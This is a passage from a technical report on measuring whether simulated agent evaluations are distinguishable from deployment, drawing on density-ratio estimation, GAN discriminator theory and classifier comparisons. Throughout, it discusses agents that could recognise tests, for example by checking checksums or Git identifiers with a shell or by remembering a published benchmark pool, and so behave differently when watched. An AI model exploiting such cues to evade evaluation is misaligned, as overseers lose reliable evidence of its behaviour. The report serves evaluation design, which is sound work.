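The tests described so far compare one pair of distributions at a time. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) used a chain of classifiers to compare two distributions too far apart for a single classifier to compare properly. They put intermediate distributions between the two, trained a classifier on each link and combined the outputs. They wanted to measure large differences, whereas an evaluator hopes to find small ones, but much of what they and later researchers learned about the method (TRE) also applies to an evaluator's chain.

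### A classifier's output as a density ratio

The density ratio r(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the number of times likelier an input x is under P than under Q. A classifier can estimate it without estimating either density. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of inputs from both sides, and let h(x) be the probability it assigns to P. By Bayes' rule the correct probability is p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and rearranging gives

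r(x) = h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

An output of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a ratio of 4. Rhodes and colleagues train with the logistic loss, which is −log h(x) for each input from P and −log(1 − h(x)) for each input from Q. Minimising this loss recovers the true ratio exactly, given unlimited data and a model that can represent that ratio.

The density ratio preserves how confident the classifier is about each task, which accuracy discards. Suppose that requests to rotate production credentials make up 0.1% of an evaluation's tasks and 2% of real ones, and that the remaining tasks look alike. The best classifier is right only 51% of the time, but the ratio of deployment to evaluation density for these requests is 20. If the agent misbehaves on half of them and on nothing else, its misbehaviour rate is 0.05% in the evaluation and 1% in deployment. An evaluator who knows the ratio can predict the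 deployment rate from the evaluation results by counting each misbehaviour 20 times. The prediction is noisy when the evaluation contains few such requests, and impossible when it contains none.

The average of log r(x) over inputs from P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from P to Q, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Unlike total variation distance (TV), KL has no upper limit, so it still distinguishes large gaps from even larger ones when TV is nearly 1.

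### Near-perfect accuracy with a wrong ratio

Rhodes and colleagues' simplest example has two bell curves centred on zero. P has a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ and Q has a standard deviation of 1. The true log ratio is

log r(x) = 13.8 − c x², with c = 5 × 10¹¹.

The classifier used this formula with the correct constant of 13.8, so c was the only parameter to fit. It was fitted by grid search, which rules out optimisation trouble. With 10,000 samples from each side, the fitted value was still far from the true one.

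A rough calculation shows why. Among 10,000 draws from P, the farthest from zero is at about 0.000004. Among 10,000 draws from Q, the nearest to zero is typically at about 0.0001. Any cut-off between these two points separates the samples perfectly, and the samples give almost no information about where in the gap it belongs. Minimising the loss on these samples gives a c around two hundred times too small. The resulting classifier is right about 99.997% of the time, against 99.9998% for the best possible one, a difference that would rarely be detectable with a held-out set of 10,000 per side. But at x = 0.00002, in the gap, the fitted ratio is about 300,000 in favour of P, while the true ratio is e¹⁸⁶ in favour of Q.

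Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared once the KL exceeded about 20 nats. That threshold is only a rule of thumb, since the bell-curve example has the same problem with a KL from P to Q of 13.3. More data helped very slowly. Over the range they plotted, multiplying the sample size by a constant factor reduced the error by only a constant amount.

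### Building the chain

The remedy rests on an identity that holds at every input:

p₀(x)/pₘ(x) = [p₀(x)/p₁(x)] × [p₁(x)/p₂(x)] × … × [pₘ₋₁(x)/pₘ(x)].

Each factor is the ratio for one link, and a classifier trained on that link estimates it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

Rhodes and colleagues build the intermediate distributions, or waymarks, from random pairs of samples, one from each end of the chain. For numerical data, they take weighted sums of the two samples, gradually shifting the weight from one to the other. For discrete data, they divide both samples into parts and replace the parts one at a time. The coding agent's chain resembles the discrete method because it swaps in one real component at a time. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) also uses this kind of chain, and each link's classifier needs only the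 model parameters up to the one that link concerns.

Rhodes and colleagues used four links for the two bell curves. Their spacing rule makes the steps uneven, but the effect is easier to see with equal steps. If the standard deviation grows by a factor of about 32 on each link, the best discriminator is right 96% of the time. About 660 of 10,000 draws from the wider curve now fall where the narrower one is denser, so the data determine the link's c quite precisely. In their experiment, TRE with 100 samples came closer to the true value than a single classifier did with 100,000.

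A chain that works well for estimating density ratios can still be useless for bounding a change in behaviour. With equal steps, the TV distance on each link is about 0.93, so the link distances sum to about 3.7. The hybrid argument then gives no informative bound, because TV distance cannot exceed 1. At each input, the log ratios of the links sum exactly to the overall log ratio, but the sum of the TV distances is only an upper bound on the overall TV distance.

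The method also worked in higher dimensions. In one test, P generated 320 numbers in correlated pairs and Q generated 320 independent numbers, and the two distributions were about 80 nats apart. A single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while TRE tracked the true value up to 80. The setting was favourable, because the classifiers could represent the true ratio and had 100,000 training samples.

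### Accuracy on long and short links

Rhodes and colleagues treat near-perfect classification as a warning. If the loss on any link falls almost to zero during training, they conclude that the link itself contains a chasm, stop the run and try a different number or spacing of waymarks. An evaluator whose discriminator scores 100% on a link can likewise split the link to get accuracies that can change as the simulator improves.

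Very fine chains have the opposite problem. Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, considered a path of distributions pₜ that runs continuously from t = 0 to t = 1. They showed that the best classifier between two neighbours a small step Δt apart has the output

h(x) ≈ ½ + ¼ s(x, t) Δt,

where s(x, t), the time score, is the rate at which log pₜ(x) changes with t. As the steps shrink, every output approaches ½ and every accuracy approaches chance. The log ratios shrink too, but there are more of them, and their sum is still the full log ratio between the ends.

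One of their examples has two two-dimensional Gaussians with unit variance in every direction, centred on (0, 0) and (4, 4). The best discriminator between them is right 99.8% of the time, and the KL divergence is 16 nats. If we move the centre from one point to the other in a hundred equal steps, the best possible accuracy on each link is 51.1%. A test with 1,000 held-out items would reject equality on a given link only about one time in six, so an evaluator could report that most links passed even though the distributions at the two ends barely overlap.

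### Errors along the chain

Since the log ratios add, so do their errors. *Mutual Information Multinomial Estimation* (2024) applies the triangle inequality to a chain of three links and finds that the error in the total is at most three times the worst link error. The total error is smaller if the link errors partly cancel. Suppose each of 25 links has a typical error of 0.1 nats. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by 0.5 nats, a factor of 1.6 in the ratio. If they all have the same sign, it is off by 2.5 nats, a factor of 12. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, warns against assuming that the error grows only with the square root of the number of links, because a misspecified model can produce errors in the same direction at every step.

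A more serious problem is that each classifier is used on inputs unlike its training data. The product needs every link ratio at the same x, so if x comes from one end of the chain, the classifier for a link near the other end was trained on nothing like it. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments. They suggested that sharing parameters between the classifiers might help them generalise.

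In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), who include all three originators of TRE, found cases where TRE does harm. They put three waymarks between two narrow, well-separated bell curves and trained the four link classifiers. Each classifier estimated its ratio accurately on samples from its own link, but the estimates and their product were wrong on samples from the two original curves.

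Their alternative trains one classifier to identify which distribution an input came from, among the two ends and all the intermediates. The difference between its scores for the two ends gives the log ratio. Because the classifier trains on inputs from the whole chain, it is never applied to a region missing from its training data. The table shows some of their results, in nats.

| Comparison | True value | Single classifier | TRE | One multi-class classifier |
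|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, centres −1 and 2 | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| One dimension, centres −2 and 2 | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 320 dimensions, same centre | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different centres | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The third row repeats the high-dimensional test on which TRE originally did so well, and TRE still comes fairly close. When the centres are moved apart, it misses more than half the gap. TRE's figure is too low in every row, so it would make the ends of a chain look closer than they are. The multi-class method's figures are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that they have no bound on its error.

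For a coding agent, the classifier that separates P₀ from P₁ is trained only on invented tasks, so its output on a real task is an extrapolation. This undermines an estimate of how much likelier that task is in deployment, but it does not affect the link's measured accuracy, which uses held-out inputs from P₀ and P₁.

### Continuous paths and recent versions

Choi and colleagues' method, DRE-∞, trains one network to estimate the time score at every point along their continuous path, then integrates the result to get the log ratio. This avoids training and running a separate classifier for each link. On the high-dimensional test its estimates matched the true values, and it beat TRE at every size they tried.

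In *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025) found a bug in the DRE-∞ code for one experiment that had made the published results worse than they should have been. They developed a faster way to learn the time score, which cut the time per training step on images of handwritten digits from 347 to 58 milliseconds with similar accuracy. Their paper also gives an error bound, which earlier work had lacked. One part of the bound shrinks as the integration uses more steps. The other part depends on the error in the learned time score, so more steps don't reduce it, and its size is unknown in practice, much like the gap between a trained discriminator and the best one in Chen and Lei's work.

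Several newer papers try to reduce the computation and make the estimates more stable. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) criticises TRE for needing a separate network per link and for only partly closing the chasm when there are few links. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) chooses the path to reduce the variance of the estimate, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the slow numerical integration with a single step. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) notes that current remedies for the chasm all need samples from both ends. An evaluator who has no deployment data can't meet this requirement by adding links.

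Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* that intermediate distributions make training easier but cannot remove the effect of a large gap when the ratio is applied. To partly remedy this mismatch between training and use, they route the path through the distribution on which the ratio will be used, so that training includes inputs of that kind. This usually reduced the error in their benchmarks, including one built from numerical summaries of encyclopaedia articles.

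### Why the estimate is not a certificate

The 80-nat result came from 100,000 training samples. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that no method can guarantee such a large value from so little data without assumptions about the distributions. Mutual information is the KL between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the result for any two sampled distributions. With N samples, a lower bound on the KL that holds with high confidence can't usefully exceed log N, which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 samples.

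The proof replaces Q with a distribution Q′ that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. About 37% of the time, a sample of N draws from Q′ contains nothing from P and is indistinguishable from a sample from Q. But Q′ gives every input at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the ratio P/Q′ never exceeds N and KL(P‖Q′) never exceeds log N. The data can't reliably rule out Q′, however far apart P and Q are. TRE estimated the 80 nats correctly because its classifiers had the right form for the problem.

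An evaluator needs an upper limit instead, and no sample can provide one for KL without assumptions. Suppose two distributions are identical except that the first produces, once in N draws, a kind of input that the second almost never produces. A sample of N draws from the first contains no such input about 37% of the time, yet the KL can be arbitrarily large if the input is rare enough under the second. The difference raises TV by only about 1/N, so TV is the safer measure for bounding a misbehaviour rate.

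TV can also be computed from the ratio, as the average of max(0, 1 − r(x)) over inputs from Q. This average would be easy to estimate from a moderate sample if the true ratio were known, but an estimate that uses a learned ratio omits any difference the classifier missed. In the Git identifiers example, where only an agent with a shell could tell real commits from invented ones, the best text-only classifier would output ½ on every input. The estimated ratio would then be 1 and the estimated TV would be 0, and the sum would stay at 0 if more links were added.

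Training a classifier on the two end distributions gives a partial check on the link classifiers. If the classifiers on three links have advantages of 0.05 each, but the end classifier has an advantage of 0.60, then by the hybrid argument the end classifier has an advantage of at least 0.20 on one of the links. The classifier trained on that link therefore missed a difference that the end classifier can detect. Running the end classifier on each link shows which link this is. If the end classifier also scores near chance on the two ends, the distributions in a link may still differ in ways that neither kind of classifier can detect.

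## Generators that fool every discriminator of limited size

If every discriminator an evaluator tries scores near chance, a better one might still tell the two distributions apart. Researchers have studied this problem mathematically for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from real ones. Training ideally ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess, and theorists study what this failure shows about the generator.

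### A finite list that passes for a rich distribution

The original analysis of GANs showed that a generator that fools a large enough discriminator, given enough data, has learned the real distribution. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, point out that "large enough" might mean exponentially large in the dimension of the data. They prove that discriminators of ordinary size can fail to detect a very poor imitation, one that only draws uniformly from a fixed list of m items sampled at random from the real distribution.

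For a class F of discriminators with outputs between 0 and 1, they define the distance between distributions μ and ν as

d(μ, ν) = max over D in F of E_μ[φ(D(x))] + E_ν[φ(1 − D(x))] − 2φ(½),

where φ is a concave function that the designer of the GAN chooses. With φ(t) = t, this is the class distance.

The theorem has these conditions:

- Each discriminator has p parameters, scaled so that together they form a vector of length at most 1.
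- Moving the parameter vector by a distance s changes the discriminator's output by at most Ls.
- φ stays between −Δ and Δ, and its slope is at most L_φ.

There is then a universal constant c such that, whenever

m ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²,

the distance between the real distribution and the list is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵖ over the draw of the list. The real distribution can be anything. Apart from the logarithm, the length of the list is proportional to the number of parameters.

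The proof is easiest to follow for φ(t) = t and parameters stored in 16 bits each. For a discriminator fixed before the list is drawn, the average output on the list is an average over m independent draws. The probability that it differs from the discriminator's average on the real distribution by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The class has at most 2^(16p) discriminators, so the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 2^(16p) times this bound, which is below 1 once m exceeds about 5.5p/ε². For parameters that vary continuously, Arora and colleagues apply the same argument to a fine grid of parameter values, then use the limit L to cover the values in between.

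The bound holds for every discriminator in the class, so giving the discriminator more training data doesn't help. Yet if the real distribution is continuous, the TV between it and the distribution over the list is 1, because the event "this item is on the list" has probability 0 under the real distribution and 1 under the other. The discriminators miss this difference because they are too small to store the list.

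With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the 16-bit calculation requires a list of about 550 million items, far more simulated repositories than anyone would write. For a list of 10,000, the calculation covers only discriminators with about 18 parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a modern network would fail against a small pool of test cases. But the usual test has a separate limitation. If the evaluator splits 10,000 distinct repositories into training and held-out sets, none appears in both, so even a huge discriminator can't recognise a held-out repository from memory.

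This matters if the agent has seen the pool before. If the pool is a random sample of real repositories that the agent has not seen, the discriminator formed by the agent and the misbehaviour check is fixed before the pool is drawn, so only the first step of the proof is needed. The misbehaviour rate on 10,000 repositories will then very likely be within about one percentage point of the true rate, however large the agent is. This argument fails if the agent saw the pool during training, for instance because someone published it as a benchmark. The agent could then recognise every repository as a test, and a discriminator trained on one half of the pool and tested on the other would not reveal this.

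According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a class distance of exactly zero implies that the distributions are identical, provided that weighted sums of discriminators in the class can approximate every bounded continuous function. But samples can only show that the distance is small, and small advantages can add up. If a discriminator is a weighted sum of simple ones, and the absolute values of the weights total 1,000, it could have an advantage of 1 even if each simple one has an advantage of only 0.001.

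### Looking for repeated faces

The theorem proves that a poor imitation can fool every discriminator of limited size, but GAN training might never produce one. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for evidence of such imitations in trained generators. They used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, a generator with N equally likely outputs will probably repeat itself within about √N samples.

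In their test, they draw s images, use an automatic similarity measure to pick the 20 closest pairs, and have a person check those pairs for near-duplicates. If about half of batches of size s contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² distinct outputs. The table gives some of their results.

| Generator and subject | Real images in the dataset | Batch size for a likely duplicate | Estimated distinct outputs |
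|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a standard image GAN: faces | over 200,000 | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to noise: faces | over 200,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN: cars | 6,000 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN: birds | 6,000 | 500 | 250,000 |

Squaring the batch size slightly overestimates the number of distinct outputs. If all outputs are equally likely, a 50% chance of a duplicate among 400 samples implies about 115,000 outputs. With that many outputs, 83% of batches of 640 should contain a duplicate, and Arora and Zhang found duplicates in 90% of them. The closest training images looked clearly different from the duplicates, so the generators had not simply memorised their data.

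The estimates assume that the outputs are about equally likely, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) also points out. A generator that produced one particular image 10% of the time would probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if its other outputs were highly varied. Arora and Zhang accept this, but reply that such a generator would also have failed to learn the distribution. The method works poorly on blurry images, and their results on bedrooms were inconclusive.

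They also trained face generators against discriminators of eight sizes, keeping the other settings fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off. This fits the theorem, since a generator needs a longer list to fool a larger discriminator, although they call the experiment a crude first test.

An evaluator can run the same duplicate check on scenarios written by a language model, which may also repeat itself. The check detects differences that are very hard to detect from single items. Looking for duplicates in batches of 400 faces gives an advantage of about 0.5 if real batches contain none, whereas a discriminator that has memorised 400 of the generator's 115,000 faces would recognise a newly generated face only 0.35% of the time.

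### Pseudorandomness as a counterexample

A generator that stores a long list must be larger than the discriminators it fools, so an evaluator can guard against it by using a discriminator larger than the generator. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, other generators can fool even discriminators larger than themselves.

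In the simplest version of the result, the target distribution is d fair coin flips. The generator stretches a seed of m random bits, where m < d, into d bits. It can produce at most 2ᵐ of the 2ᵈ possible strings, so its TV from the target is at least 1 − 2^(m−d), which is nearly 1 when m is well below d. A discriminator with unlimited time could try every seed to see whether any produces a given string. A pseudorandom generator is designed so that no feasible method can do noticeably better than guessing.

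Chen and colleagues assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. More precisely, they assume that there are constants c > 1 and k, and a family of functions, each stretching m bits to at least mᶜ bits, such that:

- each output bit depends on at most k of the input bits;
- every Boolean circuit of size polynomial in m has only a negligible advantage in telling the output from uniformly random bits.

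"Negligible" means smaller than 1/q(m) for every polynomial q, once m is large enough. Nobody has proved the assumption, but cryptographers widely believe it, and several broad families of attack provably fail against a candidate that Goldreich proposed. The generator is simple because each output bit depends on at most k inputs, and a small network of fixed size can compute any function of k bits.

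The main theorem extends this to continuous data such as images. Suppose a neural network H of constant depth and polynomial size produces the target distribution from uniformly random numbers. Chen and colleagues build a second generator by feeding H numbers whose binary digits are pseudorandom. If a discriminator could tell the two outputs apart, then running H followed by the discriminator would distinguish pseudorandom bits from random ones, which no procedure of polynomial size can do under the assumption. The discriminators include all networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), whose size, depth and sensitivity to their inputs grow at most polynomially. They can be much larger and deeper than the generator.

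The theorem measures the remaining difference by Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance stays above a fixed constant as m grows, provided the target is diverse, meaning that no distribution on only 2ᵐ points comes close to it. Chen and colleagues consider this a mild condition that any reasonable distribution of real images satisfies.

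Chen and colleagues also tried Goldreich's candidate generator with a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output. Four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, did no better than guessing on test data. They note that they can't guarantee these were the best possible discriminators. A large computing cluster could try all 2⁵⁰ seeds, about 10¹⁵, so a determined attacker could distinguish the output of this small example from random bits.

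The theorem should not worry an evaluator much, because an agent followed by an automated misbehaviour check is itself a feasible discriminator. If no feasible discriminator has more than a negligible advantage, the misbehaviour rate can't change noticeably either, even though TV is almost 1. Chen and colleagues suggest similarly that a GAN's imitation that fools every polynomial-time algorithm should be good enough for any practical use. Ordinary simulators already depend on this. A simulator started from a 128-bit seed can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different episodes, and nobody expects an agent to behave differently because the random numbers are not truly random.

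The test becomes unreliable when the evaluator's discriminators are much weaker than the agent, even if they are larger than the simulator. A small program can produce patterns that a much larger network can't detect, and the agent may have information that makes those patterns easy to detect.

The evaluator also cannot expect a mathematical proof that a simulator fools a given class of discriminators. Chen and colleagues consider generators that stretch their seed by a logarithmic factor and discriminators of constant depth whose size grows only slightly faster than the data. An unconditional proof that one such generator fools all such discriminators would be a major breakthrough in complexity theory.

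### Discriminators designed for a known family

These negative results allow the imitation to be almost anything. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, reply that an evaluator who knows what kind of generator produced the data can choose discriminators to suit it. They look for a class C with what they call restricted approximability. For any two distributions p and q in a family G, it requires

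γ_L(W(p, q)) ≲ d_C(p, q) ≲ γ_U(W(p, q)),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, d_C is the largest difference in average output that a discriminator in C achieves, and ≲ ignores constant factors. The functions γ_L and γ_U are increasing and equal 0 at 0. The left-hand inequality is what an evaluator needs: if every discriminator in C nearly fails, the distributions must be close.

For Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, very weak discriminators are enough. Bai and colleagues use functions of the form max(0, v·x + b), each of which looks at the data along a single direction. Two different Gaussians must differ in mean or spread along some direction, so one of these functions detects the difference. The class distance is at least a constant times

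(σ_min/σ_max) × W(p, q)/√d,

where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest standard deviations that the family allows. The factor of √d means that a given class distance is weaker evidence of closeness in high dimensions.

They prove a similar result for generators that are invertible neural networks. The best discriminator between p and q depends on log p(x) − log q(x), which is usually impossible to compute. But if the generator is invertible, one can run it backwards to find the noise that produced x, then compute the density of x from the density of that noise. A network with one more layer than the generator can do this. A class built from the differences of such networks contains the best discriminator for every pair in the family, and the number of samples required grows only polynomially with the dimension. A further theorem covers some generators whose outputs lie on a lower-dimensional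 surface, as natural images are thought to do.

These guarantees are consistent with Chen and colleagues' result because the conditions on the family exclude pseudorandom generators. Bai and colleagues say some such restriction is necessary, since arbitrary networks can probably implement pseudorandom functions. Their guarantees also assume that the real distribution belongs to the family, and a discriminator from C failing to tell the distributions apart is no evidence that it does.

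Suppose, for example, that every coding task, invented or real, belongs to one of 20 known types, and that tasks of the same type have the same distribution on both sides. TV is then half the sum of the absolute differences between the types' shares. A discriminator needs only the type, and 10,000 tasks from each side would be enough to estimate TV to within a few hundredths. If invented bug reports differ from real ones in some other way, the estimate will miss that difference.

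Bai and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data, including points on a circle and on a spiral. During GAN training, they repeatedly trained a new discriminator to measure the distance between the GAN's output and the target, and this measure closely followed the Wasserstein distance. They remark that on real datasets a well-trained discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's output from the data, even though the GAN's own discriminator had trouble doing so. They suspect the cause is poor optimisation rather than a shortage of data or a weak discriminator class. An evaluator who has used one discriminator to improve a simulator should therefore train a new one to test it.

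### Where an evaluation chain fits

An evaluation chain usually lies somewhere between these cases. Nobody designs simulated tools to hide a pattern from discriminators. A language model that makes up a directory listing is likely to get many details slightly wrong, such as dates, file sizes and author names, and a discriminator needs to detect only one of them. Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely ever to produce their generator, and a simulator that nobody trained against a discriminator seems even less likely to end up like it. A discriminator's failure to tell two distributions apart is therefore some evidence that they are close, though how much is a matter of judgement.

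The guarantees of Bai and colleagues don't apply either, because users' tasks don't come from a known family. Ordinary software also contains cryptography, which can make a simulation hard to detect even if nobody intended it. For example, package managers record a checksum for each package they download, a long string computed from its contents. Suppose a simulated tool prints a file with an invented checksum, while a real tool prints the correct one. A text classifier that sees both the file and the checksum has enough information to detect the fake, but it would have to learn to compute checksums, which is very unlikely to happen through training on examples. An agent with a shell can check the checksum with one command, as in the Git identifiers example.

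In principle, a model could also respond to a cue that no outside discriminator can recognise. The Alignment Research Center explores this possibility in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

An evaluator can also accidentally make the situation more like GAN training by revising a simulator until a particular judge can no longer identify it. This process selects for differences that the judge misses. The judge's failure is then partly a result of that selection, so it is weaker evidence of closeness than the same score from a judge that wasn't used in the revisions.

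## Weak and strong classifiers on the same data, in particle physics and model distillation

When one discriminator fails, the obvious precaution is to try another. Two projects each applied several discriminators to the same pairs of distributions, so they provide evidence of how much the choice of discriminator can change the answer. One project compared fast and slow simulations of particle showers, and the other compared the answers of language models with those of smaller models trained to imitate them.

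### Simulated particle showers

A calorimeter measures a particle's energy by stopping it in dense material. The particle sets off a shower of secondary particles, and the detector records how much energy they deposit in each part of its volume. Physicists simulate these showers with a program called Geant4, which tracks the secondary particles through the material. Simulation takes the largest share of the computing time at the Large Hadron Collider's two main experiments, so physicists want to replace Geant4 with generative models that learn from its output and produce similar showers much faster.

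In *CaloFlow*, Krause and Shih (2021) proposed judging such a model by training a classifier to tell its showers from Geant4's. Their classifier identified showers from a GAN with nearly 100% accuracy but was less accurate on showers from their own model, a normalising flow (a type of invertible neural network). In *CaloFlow II* (2021), they made generation 500 times faster by training a second network to copy the first, and reported the same high fidelity by the classifier measure.

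Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *CaloChallenge 2022*, extended this approach to 59 sets of showers from 31 models. They divided the detector's volume into small cells called voxels, with 368 voxels for showers started by photons and 533 for those started by pions. Two further datasets contain electron showers in a different, idealised detector, which one dataset divides into 6,480 voxels and the other into 40,500. They trained three kinds of classifier:

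- **Voxel network:** a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, which receives the energy in every voxel.
- **Summary network:** a network of the same design, which receives quantities that physicists compute from the voxels, such as the energy in each layer of the detector, the shower's centre and width there, and the share of voxels with no energy.
- **ResNet:** an 18-layer convolutional network, which treats the shower as a three-dimensional image. They used it only on the electron data.

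For the electron data, each side supplied 60,000 showers for training, 20,000 for choosing the best stage of training and 20,000 for the final measurement. Each classifier's AUROC is the average over ten training runs from different random starting points. The table gives results for some of the generative models, with a comparison of two Geant4 samples in the first row.

| Source of showers | Voxels | Voxel network | Summary network | ResNet |
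|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geant4 | 6,480 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| CaloDREAM | 6,480 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.681 |
| CaloDiffusion | 6,480 | 0.577 | 0.591 | 0.680 |
| CaloScore | 6,480 | 0.595 | 0.666 | 0.795 |
| SuperCalo | 6,480 | 0.694 | 0.757 | 0.986 |
| CaloINN | 6,480 | 0.743 | 0.865 | 0.994 |
| CaloVAE+INN | 6,480 | 0.907 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| CaloDiT | 6,480 | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.988 |
| CaloDiffusion | 40,500 | 0.561 | 0.607 | 0.656 |
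| Convolutional L2LFlows | 40,500 | 0.588 | 0.733 | 0.919 |
| CaloDREAM | 40,500 | 0.630 | 0.524 | 0.802 |
| CaloPointFlow | 40,500 | 0.720 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

The ResNet had a higher AUROC than the voxel network on all 32 sets of electron showers, although both used the same voxels. For SuperCalo, the voxel network's result implies a TV of at least 0.22, and the ResNet's implies at least 0.83. For CaloDREAM on the larger dataset, the summary network's AUROC of 0.524 implies a TV of at least 0.02, while the ResNet's implies at least 0.37.

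Repeating the training would not have revealed this problem. Over ten runs, the summary network's AUROC for CaloDREAM had a standard deviation of 0.004, but that figure measures only how much the result depends on the random starting point, not how precisely the AUROC measures the distance.

The ResNet was the stronger classifier despite having fewer weights. From the layer sizes Krause and colleagues give, it has at most about 8 million, while the voxel network has about 17 million on the smaller electron dataset and 87 million on the larger. A convolutional network applies the same small filters throughout the image, so it can learn a local pattern from examples anywhere in the shower. The voxel network is fully connected and has to learn the pattern separately at each position. An evaluator who ranked these discriminators by parameter count would get the order wrong.

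### Where the ranking held and where it changed

On each of the two electron datasets, the same three generative models were the hardest to distinguish from Geant4 for all three classifiers. On the smaller dataset, they were CaloDREAM, CaloDiffusion and CaloScore. On the larger one, they were CaloDiffusion, CaloDREAM and the convolutional version of L2LFlows, though each classifier put them in a different order.

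Lower in the ranking, a model's position depended more on the classifier. On the smaller dataset, the voxel network ranked SuperCalo fourth of 17 and CaloDiT sixteenth, while the ResNet ranked them ninth and tenth. A physicist choosing among the best few models could have relied on any of these classifiers, but their agreement about which models were best didn't show how far those models were from Geant4.

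The ResNet separated most of the weaker models from Geant4 almost perfectly, so it was less useful for ranking them. Krause and colleagues therefore used fully connected networks in their final comparisons of model quality against speed and size. Evaluators may similarly want a weaker classifier to track progress on a simulator and the strongest one available to look for remaining differences.

The summary network's features are computed from the voxels and the incoming particle's energy. The voxel network receives both, so the best possible classifier on its input must do at least as well as any classifier on the summary features. Yet the summary network often did better than the voxel network. On CaloVAE+INN, its AUROC was 1.000, against 0.907 for the voxel network. Krause and colleagues conclude that the voxel network falls short of the best possible classifier. By the same reasoning,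 the ResNet also falls short, with an AUROC of 0.993 on the same showers.

An evaluator can run this check on any link, for instance by comparing a classifier trained on whole transcripts with one given only file sizes, timestamps and message lengths. If the classifier with less input does better, the transcript classifier has failed to use some of the information in its own input. The transcript classifier may still be far from the best possible one even if it does better.

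Which of the two fully connected networks does better depends on the generative model's mistakes. On the pion data, the voxel network had the higher AUROC for diffusion models and normalising flows, and the summary network had the higher AUROC for most of the other types. Krause and colleagues suggest that the first group reproduces the correlations that determine the summary quantities and errs mainly in low-energy voxels, while the second group gets those correlations wrong. DNNCaloSim had the lowest AUROC of the 12 pion entries with the voxel network (0.676) but the fifth lowest with the summary network (0.819).

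A test based on MMD, the kernel measure of distance, was even less sensitive. When Krause and colleagues applied it to the summary features of photon showers, the results for CaloDiffusion and CaloScore were consistent with zero distance, but the voxel network distinguished the same showers from Geant4's with AUROCs of 0.635 and 0.751, respectively.

In the pion data, the voxel network also distinguished one Geant4 sample from the other, with an AUROC of 0.609, where 0.5 would be expected if the samples came from the same distribution. ATLAS, the experiment that supplied the data, had produced the two samples with slightly different versions of its software. The physicists knew about the change and considered it too small to matter. But a generative model that copied the training sample perfectly would also have scored 0.609 against the second sample, so scores near that level are weak evidence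 about the model's quality. Evaluators can measure such a baseline by running their discriminators on two samples of real deployment data, perhaps collected in different weeks.

### Telling a student model from its teacher

Distillation trains a smaller language model, the student, to imitate the answers of a larger one, the teacher. Developers often judge the student by how similar its answers are in meaning to the teacher's. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) argues that they should also ask whether an adversary can tell which model wrote an answer.

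Hasan defines this with a game borrowed from cryptography. A hidden coin toss b decides whether the teacher or the student will answer. The adversary sends up to q prompts, possibly choosing each one after reading the earlier answers, and then makes a guess b′. The student is (ε, q, t, 𝔸)-behaviourally indistinguishable from the teacher if

|Pr[b′ = b] − ½| ≤ ε

for every adversary in the class 𝔸 that makes at most q queries and stays within a computing budget t. The definition is also relative to a stated distribution of prompts. Hasan calls the left-hand side the advantage, which is half the advantage used in this report. An experiment can try only some members of 𝔸, so the highest accuracy it finds gives a lower bound on ε, just as a trained discriminator gives a lower bound on a class distance.

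Hasan used teachers with about 3 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families, and students with 0.5 billion and 1 billion. The 5,000 prompts covered ten categories, including coding, reasoning, formatting and safety. Hasan trained the students on the teachers' answers to 4,000 of the prompts, using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and kept the other 1,000 for evaluation.

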